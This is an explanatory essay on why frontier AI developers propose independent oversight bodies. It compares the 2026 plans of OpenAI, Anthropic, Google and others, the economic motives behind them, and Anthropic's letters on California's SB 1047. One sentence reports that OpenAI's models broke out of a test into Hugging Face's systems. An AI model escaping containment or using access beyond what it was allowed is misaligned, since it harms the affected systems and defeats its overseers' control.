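# Why AI companies accept independent oversight bodies, and what they dispute about them

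## What an AI oversight body does and which ones have been proposed

An AI oversight body is an organisation outside an AI company that sets standards for the company's models, checks those models, or can impose consequences. In the United States, the nearest federal equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests new models under voluntary arrangements with their developers. Between June and September 2026, the leading American developers, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), published or joined plans for more formal oversight.

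Within five weeks that summer, the heads of three rival companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each published a plan for regulating the most capable AI models. All three wanted outsiders to test these models before release and the United States to lead, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*.

The companies are asking for an overseer but disagree about nearly every power it would hold. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that a government office test models and that developers still decide whether to release them. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) calls for government to be able to block or deter a dangerous release. Google prefers a private body, funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), a comparison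 of five developers, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects any review before release.

All the plans refer to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and frontier developers, the companies that build them. Nobody has settled which models qualify. Lawmakers have often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, because a developer can count operations before it knows what the finished model can do. Anthropic would set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) accepts 10²⁶ FLOP, but only until someone writes a test of capability.

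An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so for these models a check before release matters more than a check afterwards.

### The four jobs

Oversight covers setting standards, testing models or auditing companies against those standards, deciding whether models can be released, and punishing breaches. One organisation can do all of these jobs or only one.

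Several of the proposals are modelled on American finance, where a single private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), does most of the oversight of stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Google cites the same arrangement in electricity, where the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, and notes that the agency keeps an ultimate veto in such cases.

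A hypothetical release shows how the jobs of an oversight body differ. Suppose a developer has just trained a model that is far better at biology than its predecessor.

Someone must first define what counts as too dangerous and how to measure it. A standard might require that the model, with its safeguards on, not give a novice expert-level help in making a pathogen, and that skilled testers spend a set number of hours trying to get around those safeguards. Google would give the job of setting such standards to its proposed body. In the meantime, it would have each developer publish and follow its own safety framework, so outsiders could hold a company only to what it chose to promise.

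The developer next runs its own tests and writes up the results, and then outsiders test the model. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would do this with help and data from national security agencies. Under Anthropic's, the developer would engage an independent evaluator, who would get the unredacted risk report, access to the company's most capable models and the right to ask questions, and would then publish a review. The outsiders might find, for example, that a patient user can persuade the model to answer requests it had refused.

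The same company could pass a procedural audit, which checks whether a company followed its own published safety process, because it ran every test it had promised to run. It would still fail a substantive audit, in which the auditor asks whether the model and its safeguards meet an outside standard of safety. When a company says it welcomes audits, it therefore matters which kind it means.

Suppose the model is now ready for release and has a known weakness. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI recommends a fix, but the developer may release the model anyway if it publishes the finding and its response. If CAISI has not finished by a legal deadline, the developer may release the model without penalty. Under Google's plan, the developer attests to the new body that it followed its framework and applied appropriate standards, which this developer could probably do in good faith. Anthropic offers lawmakers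 several options. If the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, a government agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. One version of the proposal would require the agency to go to court for any of these.

Finally, suppose the model goes on sale, and six months later an employee reveals that the company had reported a cybersecurity test it never ran. Anthropic would let the agency seek civil penalties that scale with the company's worldwide revenue and rise with each repeat violation. OpenAI calls for "enforceable consequences" when companies break their transparency, reporting and safety duties, but does not assign CAISI to impose them. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September has no announced penalties.

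A company can therefore sincerely ask for outside standards and tests while opposing any outside power to stop a release. OpenAI takes this position. If a body can only set standards and run tests, its effect on what companies do depends on whether the public sees its findings and whether a court, a regulator or a large customer acts on them.

### Independent of whom

Every proposal promises independence of some kind, and the word has two senses that people often run together.

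An oversight body's independence from the companies can be judged by who pays for it, who sits on its board, and where its staff came from and hope to work next. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial interest in the developer and no major conflict of interest among the people doing the review. It also lists ways to protect that independence, such as a common industry fund in place of direct fees, a waiting period before an evaluator's staff may join a developer, and random assignment of evaluators to companies in high-stakes cases.

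Google would separate the body from industry less strictly. Industry would fund it, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Google argues that such a body could pay market-rate salaries and so hire people who understand the models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis also cites the cost of the computing power needed for large-scale testing. Both points are fair, but a body that depends on its members for its budget has a reason to keep them content. This is a common route to regulatory capture, in which companies steer a regulator towards their own interests.

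The other sense is independence from the government of the day. An agency that takes no industry money can still favour one company over another because the president does. This worry gained some support in early August 2026, when the White House and the large developers agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models and the administration decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that, as a result, the public could not learn which models the framework covered or what thresholds it used.

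That same month ARI (2026) went further, writing that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI is an advocacy group, and its description is hard to reconcile with the word "voluntary". Still, if the criteria are secret, a company that the government asks to wait cannot know whether its rival would have had to wait too. Anthropic's framework includes safeguards aimed at this problem. The agency would hold equally capable models to the same standard, no developer could gain or lose on grounds unrelated to its models' capabilities and evaluation record, and a company could challenge a decision in court on a fast schedule.

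Independence from industry and independence from government conflict. The usual remedy for a body too close to its industry is government supervision, which gives influence to whoever holds office. OpenAI would have the director of CAISI report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet-level official, which keeps the office away from company money but puts it near the president. A body that the companies run among themselves is further from the president's influence but depends on company money.

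### The proposals, in order of date

According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Microsoft had already suggested in 2023 that a new regulator should license both the release of highly capable models and the data centres used to train them. The plans below shaped the argument in 2026.

- 3 June 2026: OpenAI announced its plan in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Congress would make CAISI permanent and have it set standards, certify outside assessors and, once it has the staff and expertise, evaluate the most capable models before release.
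- June 2026: Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework. Developers would have to engage independent evaluators, and a government agency would gain authority to fine companies and to block or deter dangerous releases.
- 25 June 2026: Google proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), which industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Kent Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's announcement of the plan, described the audits as voluntary.
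- 14 July 2026: Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body on the FINRA model. Developers would at first choose to share models with it up to 30 days before release, and later a model would have to pass its tests to enter the American market.
- 10 August 2026: Zuckerberg published the essay "The Future Is for Everyone". He proposed that companies give the government partly trained models and the help of technical staff while training is still under way, and warned that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead.
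- September 2026: OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a shared body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) recorded. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave its tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and reported that it would have no government oversight.
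- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review what the auditors find.

The three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. As of early December, they do not appear to have done so. They have not said what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. According to 李's Chinese summary of the reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, they also had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or leave that to CAISI and outside firms.

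The White House accord would create only a limited oversight body. President Trump told reporters that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He called the accord "morally binding". The government announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, according to Chinese state media (央视新闻, *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议*, 2026).

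The table shows who would do each of the four jobs. Zuckerberg's essay has no row because he proposes that companies share models with the government and, according to the published summary of his position, doesn't propose a new overseer.

| Proposal | Sets standards | Tests or audits | Decides on release | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | CAISI, plus outside assessors and yearly auditors | Developer | Penalties promised, enforcer not named |
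| Anthropic's framework | Developers write their own frameworks; government sets standards for evaluators | Independent evaluators, later perhaps a government agency | Developer, unless the agency or a court steps in | Agency, through civil penalties |
| Google's FARO | FARO | Independent auditors, who report to FARO | Developer, after attesting to FARO | FARO would enforce its rules; penalties not listed |
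| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Developer at first; later the model must pass | Not stated, beyond exclusion from the US market |
| SAFA | SAFA | Auditors whom SAFA certifies; its own role in testing undecided | Not reported | Not set out |
| White House Joint Commitment | The companies, in regular meetings | An external auditor for each company | Developer | Nobody |

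Published accounts disagree about whether OpenAI supports an oversight body with power over model releases. Constantin wrote in July that all three laboratory heads wanted a body able to restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI had not addressed the point in the two documents they used. OpenAI's June blueprint, which was not one of them, settles the question by stating that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments".

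## Why a company would support oversight of itself

A company could have at least six motives for asking for an overseer, and the kind it asks for would depend on the motive. For example, a developer needs a rule that binds its rivals if it wants them to slow down, but not if it only wants a badge to show customers.

### Escape from a race

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to develop their next model carefully or fast. Careful work means longer testing and a later release. If both are careful, each gets 3, in some unit of profit or advantage. If both are fast, each gets 1, because they split the same market and run a higher risk of an accident. If only one is fast, it takes most of the market and gets 4, while the careful one gets 0. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the first step. The table gives one company's result.

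| The company's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Fast, with no rule | 4 | 1 |
| Fast, with a penalty of 2 on speed | 2 | −1 |

With no rule, a company does better by going fast whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival is fast. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. A penalty of 2 for going fast lowers the payoffs for speed from 4 and 1 to 2 and −1, which are below the 3 and 0 for being careful. Both companies then choose care, get 3 each, and never incur the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect.

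If the penalty applies to only one company, that company still does best by being careful, while its rival does best by going fast. The bound company then gets 0, down from 1 before the rule, and the rival gets 4. A company can therefore, without contradiction, support a rule that covers everyone and oppose one that covers only itself.

Hassabis describes the field as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race", and his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Charter expresses a similar worry, that a race late in AI development would leave no time for precautions. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, joined Elon Musk in saying that AI development needs to slow down. According to ABC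 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the leading developers could in theory slow down at any time, but competition makes this difficult, so their proposals depend on joint action and to some extent on government.

Companies can revisit the choice between careful and fast over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that keep choosing whether to race or pause while a safety threshold, such as the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate. In one cooperative pattern, the company in front races to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up, while the company behind always races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises results that the economists Fudenberg and Koh derived for such a race. They found that companies can go on racing forever when the risk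 is low but not when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. If hidden capabilities do have this effect, an overseer with the right to inspect each company could help them slow down even without the power to issue fines.

A company that wants out of a race needs the rule to cover every developer that could overtake it, including foreign ones and those that release open-weight models. It has little reason to care whether the rule covers small companies. It should worry most about a competitor the rule doesn't cover, and this is the core of Zuckerberg's objection to delays. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that slowing American releases could let foreign models get ahead, in which case the penalty would apply to only one company. Hassabis's plan partly addresses this by covering frontier models from any country if their developers want to sell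 them in the United States, but it would not slow a Chinese developer's work for other markets.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can also benefit from a rule that hurts its competitors more. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year for lawyers, auditors and security staff. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and 40% for a start-up with $50 million.

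Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why raising a competitor's costs can work better than a price war. A company that cuts prices to ruin a competitor loses money first and may never get it back. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, the competitor produces less, and the dominant company can charge more or sell more straight away, even if the competitor survives. The tactic is profitable when it raises the price the dominant company can charge by more than it raises that company's average cost. Their example is a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the company behind it. Hviid and Olczak (2016), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that in many models of markets with few sellers, a company can profit from higher fixed costs even if its own rise as much as its rivals' or more, because fewer rivals remain.

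A size threshold removes most of this effect. If the rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing, and the smallest company still covered pays 4%. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets a threshold of $500 million in AI revenue, with an alternative test based on research spending.

The threshold does not prevent every way of burdening a rival. A company that runs its models on its own servers could easily meet a duty to withdraw a dangerous model after release, but a developer of open-weight models could not, whatever its size. The "frontier" label could also help the companies that hold it. Hassabis said that this status would be a "prestige kind of asset", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). An exempt start-up would lack the label, although any developer could earn it by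 meeting the benchmarks.

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, raised this suspicion in the podcast *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), asking Walker whether Google's plan was one more attempt by big technology firms to build a "regulatory moat". Walker called the questions fair and said that standards have to keep pace with the technology, which requires people at the cutting edge. He did not address the question about a moat. A company that wanted a moat would oppose exemptions for small companies. It would also prefer duties that cost every company about the same, such as paperwork and compulsory auditors, to fees or fines that grow with revenue.

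### Heading off stricter law

Companies may accept mild rules because they fear harsher ones. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats the public as a possible entrant into politics, much as economists treat a company that may enter a market. To enter, people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby, and they will do so only if the law they could win is worth the effort.

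Suppose a strict law would be worth 6 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 5, so the campaign goes ahead. If companies first make voluntary changes worth 2 to the public, the law would add only 4, and the campaign would no longer be worthwhile. The companies would avoid the law by doing a third of what it would have required.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that American companies released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of new regulation grew, using membership of conservation groups as a sign of that threat. Self-regulation of this kind can therefore change what companies do, but because it depends on the threat, there is reason to doubt that it would continue once the threat had passed. Lenox (2004) observed in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the companies hope to convince the legislature that they can police themselves.

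In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Google had published its plan in June, so fear of the reaction to that incident cannot explain it. AI companies had plenty to fear that summer. Frazier told Walker that people in Washington were now casually discussing kill switches and government ownership of AI companies. Walker presented Google's plan as a middle path between heavy regulation and none.

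By early September the White House was considering two industry-run options: a body modeled on FINRA and a voluntary ratings scheme like the one for films. In *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, Constantin (2026) saw a pattern in which binding reviews became voluntary after companies talked to officials. That pattern fits the idea that companies support oversight to avoid binding rules, but it fits equally well with a government that never wanted such rules. Fortune (2026) noted that the administration had repeatedly ruled out a licensing regime for AI.

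A body would best serve this purpose if companies could set it up quickly and show it to legislators, and if it had no power to stop a release. Its founders would want any later law to adopt it instead of something stronger.

### One rule instead of many

In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners at first. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call".

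The 30-day review in his own plan could last longer than the delay to Anthropic's models. But a company can plan a launch around a review it knows about in advance, which it can't do with a sudden order.

Lawfare reported that in July the White House was studying a proposal for an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. Bloomberg's sources, cited in PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models*, said the plan was meant partly to satisfy technology companies that found the government's approach inconsistent. OpenAI and Anthropic had both protested that the earlier restrictions were excessive.

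State laws create a similar problem, since a developer that sells across the country may have to satisfy each state as well as the federal government. Congress can end this through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A company that mainly wants uniform rules would therefore want a single national overseer with published criteria and deadlines, and preemption of state laws. It could accept strict standards, within limits. OpenAI's proposed legal deadline for CAISI's reviews fits this motive well. Anthropic's position fits less well, because the company opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own framework.

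### Trust from customers, insurers and investors

A bank that buys access to an AI model cannot easily tell whether the developer tested it well. If careful and careless developers give the same sales pitch, the bank won't pay extra for care, and the careful developer cannot recover what it spent on testing. A credible mark of approval from an outside body would help the bank tell them apart. Walker compares the standard he wants to the Good Housekeeping seal, which is given to consumer products in the United States. Insurers could use such a mark too, because they need to measure a developer's risk before they can price a policy.

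A certification mark would not fix every incentive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. In this model, competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it is not fully paid for the value its safety work creates. Certification would help only as far as the provider could charge for being certified.

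Investors have become more important as Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to sell shares in what could be record-breaking public offerings. OpenAI has said it will not go public in 2026 while it continues its safety efforts, ABC News reported. Anyone buying shares in such a company has to consider the chance that the government will suddenly freeze its main product. A known procedure makes that risk easier to judge, so a company that wants investors' trust also has a reason to want predictable rules.

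A company's reputation also depends on what its competitors do. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, suggested to the Associated Press that the AI industry might measure success as airlines do, by years without a crash. A crash frightens other airlines' passengers too, so even a careful airline benefits when someone checks the careless ones. Walker says that a recent survey of more than sixty countries found Americans the least optimistic about AI, which is a problem for every developer.

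A company that supports oversight to win customers' trust needs an auditor they recognise and a test that some applicants fail, because a seal that everyone gets would do little to set the company apart. The auditor doesn't need the power to block a model, and the company may well prefer to keep its own failures private.

### Belief that the risk is grave

The heads of these companies may believe their own warnings about AI. Anthropic names four sources of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. As evidence that the danger is growing, it says that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Hassabis warns of cyberattacks and possibly nuclear and biological threats, and says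 that the technology is advancing faster than people's understanding of it.

Zuckerberg writes that he does not understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. In the race game, a company that believes in the danger still does better by going fast if its rival does. It may also think the world is safer with itself in front. But an insincere company could give the same reasons, so they are little evidence that a company believes what it says.

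Actions that require a sacrifice would be better evidence. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops, whatever its rivals did. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A company that only wanted to escape a race would have no reason to make that commitment alone. But hosting evaluators slows development much less than holding back a model would, and a company that wanted investors' trust could make the same offer.

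A company that sincerely believes AI can be dangerous would want oversight to cover any dangerous model, including those it uses only in its own work, and would let someone stop a release, including its own. It should accept an exemption for small companies only if it thinks they cannot yet build anything dangerous. It may also find its beliefs harder to act on after selling shares. Lenox notes that the owners of tightly held private firms may give up some profit for the public good.

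### The theory of regulatory capture

Economists have long been suspicious of companies that welcome regulation. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no company has, to keep out new competitors. A cash subsidy is less attractive because newcomers would enter the industry to share it. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

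He also tested the theory on trucks, which were taking freight from American railways in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, weight limits tended to be tighter where railways made shorter hauls, which they were most likely to lose to trucks.

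Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though his article became identified with the idea. A retrospective in ProMarket says that he overclaimed. Some of his own evidence complicates the idea that big companies write the rules for themselves. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest got 3.8%. Stigler explained the difference by arguing that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

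*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how regulations win public support. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support the same laws because they sell more when bars are closed. An AI company can have both kinds of motive, since it may fear its own technology and also profit from a rule that hampers its competitors.

AI seems especially open to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to the speed of innovation, the concentration of resources in a few companies, and how much more those companies know than officials do. Officials who recognise their own ignorance ask the companies for advice, even though the companies have a stake in the answer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that this can happen without anyone being corrupt.

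Zuckerberg, in a related charge against his rivals, objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. In his view, the most dangerous course is for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even if they call this responsible. He argues that rules restricting who may use powerful AI would give a few institutions too much power, whatever anyone intended. He does not accuse his rivals of inventing the danger to shut others out. His objection applies most to a system in which an agency licenses models or limits who may use them. It is much weaker against a duty to test a model and publish the results, since the developer remains free to release it.

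The standard reply to capture arguments is that a rule with self-interested supporters may still be a good rule. Whether Sunday closing reduces drinking doesn't depend on why bootleggers supported it. The economist Sam Peltzman gives two modern cases, according to the Conversable Economist (2022). Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the market. Someone who accepts both points may still want tested medicines and sounder banks. Capture theory is more useful for deciding which parts of a proposal to examine, such as its fixed costs, exemptions and board seats, than for deciding whether to reject it.

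### What laggards gain from opposing rules

Bernoff argues in *Why I don't trust Mark Zuckerberg and his "AI future for everyone"* that leaders in technology markets prefer to keep their products closed, while companies that are behind argue for openness, which serves their interests by eroding the lead. He puts Meta in the third tier of AI developers. Chan and Ortutay (2026) quoted a supporter of open-source AI who was also suspicious of Meta. He said that if everyone used systems Meta had designed, even fully open ones, only Meta would benefit.

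Zuckerberg writes that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable". A rule that delays every release by a month keeps the companies in the same order, which suits the leader. A trailing company would gain more from the arrangement in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the leader pauses and the company behind keeps going.

*The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal review of its models. According to *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026), Zuckerberg objected to the planned regulator in August, on a call that President Trump had placed. He argued that its appointees should share the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to abandon it. An opponent of a regulator can still try to influence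 who runs it, which the capture theory would also predict.

Zuckerberg may still be right about the drawbacks of delay, and Meta does not reject all oversight. He says Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He thinks an industry-wide version of this process would help.

### Which motives the evidence can separate

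Each motive implies an answer to each of the questions that companies have had to address in their proposals. The table shows the answers to expect from a company acting on each motive alone.

| Motive | Exempt small developers? | Let an outsider stop a release? | Accept a rule that binds it alone? | Override state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from a race | Yes, unless they can catch up | Yes, if rivals face the same | No | Doesn't matter much |
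| Raising rivals' costs | No | If it hurts rivals more | No | Only if rivals' costs stay high |
| Heading off stricter law | Doesn't matter much | No | Yes, if mild | Yes |
| One rule instead of many | Doesn't matter much | Yes, on known criteria | Only if it brings certainty | Yes |
| Trust | Doesn't matter much | Not needed | Yes, if it impresses buyers | Doesn't matter much |
| Belief in grave risk | Only if they pose little danger | Yes | Yes, if it lowers the risk | Only for a stronger federal law |

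The proposed exemptions are the clearest evidence that the leading companies aren't mainly trying to burden start-ups. Anthropic would exempt developers below its size thresholds, and Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities. The exemptions don't show whether the leading companies hope to burden Meta, because Meta is large enough for the rules to cover it.

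Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, and it would keep state laws in force until Congress passes something at least as strong. Both positions are hard to explain if the company's aim is to prevent strict law or to get a single national rule, however weak. OpenAI refuses to give CAISI power over releases, as one would expect from a company that wanted trust or feared stricter law. That refusal is weaker evidence about what OpenAI believes, since a company can think the danger is grave and still not trust a government office with that power.

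A company's public positions do not show whether it supports oversight to escape a race or out of sincere belief. Either motive would lead it to ask for a binding rule that covers all its serious competitors, and fear of an accident is one reason to want to escape one. A company that held back a valuable model while its rivals carried on would show that it was not only trying to escape a race. It is also hard to tell whether a company wants to gain trust or to prevent new laws while the threat of those laws persists, because a voluntary body with a public seal serves both aims. If the threat faded, a company that wanted trust would keep paying for the body.

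Making a proposal also commits a company to much less than supporting a binding bill that might pass. A company can ask for a strict law that it does not expect Congress to pass, or for a mild one because it thinks the White House will accept nothing else. Fortune called Hassabis's plan "politically astute" for the second reason.

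## What companies did when binding laws were proposed

A bill that might pass tests a company's support for oversight more than a regulation plan the company publishes itself, because the company chooses every term of its own plan and nobody is about to vote on it. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so most of the evidence comes from California, New York and Illinois.

### Licensing in 2023

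In 2023, executives at OpenAI and Microsoft asked Congress for a federal agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. Google disagreed. That April, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, had asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. According to Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*, Google answered that a technical agency should advise existing regulators. Banking regulators would deal with AI in lending, and medical regulators with AI in diagnosis. Google held the same view a year later, when Walker (2024), in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, argued that AI did not need a single set of rules, just as engines did not need a "Department of Engines".

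OpenAI and Google have both changed their positions since 2023. The licensing agency OpenAI suggested then could have refused it permission to release a model, whereas OpenAI's 2026 blueprint leaves that decision with the developer. Google's FARO would be a specialised AI body, although a private one. In 2023 neither company faced a bill that would have made its suggestion law.

People who worked on AI safety and governance strongly favoured outside checks at the time. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that the companies should have third parties audit their models. The sample was small, and the researchers chose whom to ask. The respondents also answered for themselves, so the result does not show that their employers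 would accept a legal duty to admit auditors.

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's two letters

California's Senate Bill 1047, proposed in 2024, would have required AI developers to set up safety procedures before training a model. Before using or releasing the model, they would have had to assess its risks and have a third party audit the assessment. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the process.

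OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. It argued that the federal government should handle weapons risks because they concern national security, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. But Imbue, a company that said it might one day build a model large enough for the law to cover, supported it.

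Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was largely right, because OpenAI's main objection was that states should not regulate frontier models at all, which would have applied equally to a much weaker state bill. Two years later OpenAI was endorsing state laws on frontier models, so either it had changed its mind about state regulation or it had objected to SB 1047's terms more than its letter suggested.

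In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written, and listed the changes that would win its support. One was to eliminate the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic thought the office would have a broad and vague mandate in a field without established practices, no first-hand experience of building frontier models, and enough latitude to do damage "depending on its opinions or political agenda".

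Anthropic's other main objection was to what it called pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to sue a developer before its model had hurt anyone. If a developer published a safety plan with no test of whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, the original bill would have let the state sue because the plan was inadequate. Anthropic's version would have let developers decide what to put in their plans. The state could still act if a developer failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If the missing test contributed to a catastrophe, the inadequate plan would make the developer more likely to be liable.

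Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. When the company first applied its own safety policy to a product, it found the policy full of ambiguities. A state office might write bad rules and make everyone follow them. This is a serious argument, but liability after the event also has limits, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds what it owns, and some of the possible catastrophes could kill thousands of people.

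The letter also asked legislators to extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, narrow whistleblower protections, and drop a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who buy large amounts of computing power.

Legislators partly addressed Anthropic's objections. They dropped the proposed division and narrowed enforcement before harm occurred, but moved some of the division's powers to an existing state agency, which could issue binding requirements for auditors. Developers would have to undergo audits but not adopt the auditors' recommendations. On 21 August, the date of OpenAI's letter of opposition, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that the audits might drift from the bill's core safety aims and that the attorney general could seek court orders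 before any harm occurred.

Newsom vetoed the bill. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reported that he did so partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists. His spokesperson told Politico that no single stakeholder engineers the governor's decisions on AI.

In 2026 Anthropic asked for much of what it had wanted California to remove. That July, it repeated its call for the government to have the power to check what companies say about safety, fine companies that neglect safety and, ultimately, delay or stop the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe (Anthropic, 2026).

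Anthropic's position has changed, but less than it appears to have. In its first 2024 letter, Anthropic had already accepted that the state could act against an imminent catastrophic risk. In its second, it predicted that more prescriptive rules might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years", once the industry knew what good practice was. Its position changed on that schedule, so it would be unfair to call the change sudden. Anthropic now argues that models have advanced so quickly that transparency alone is no longer enough. That argument is about danger, whereas the 2024 letters made the case for prescriptive rules depend on settled knowledge of what works, and the danger can grow before that knowledge is settled. The circumstances also differ, because in 2024 Anthropic was responding to a bill that others had written and that was close to passing.

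### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

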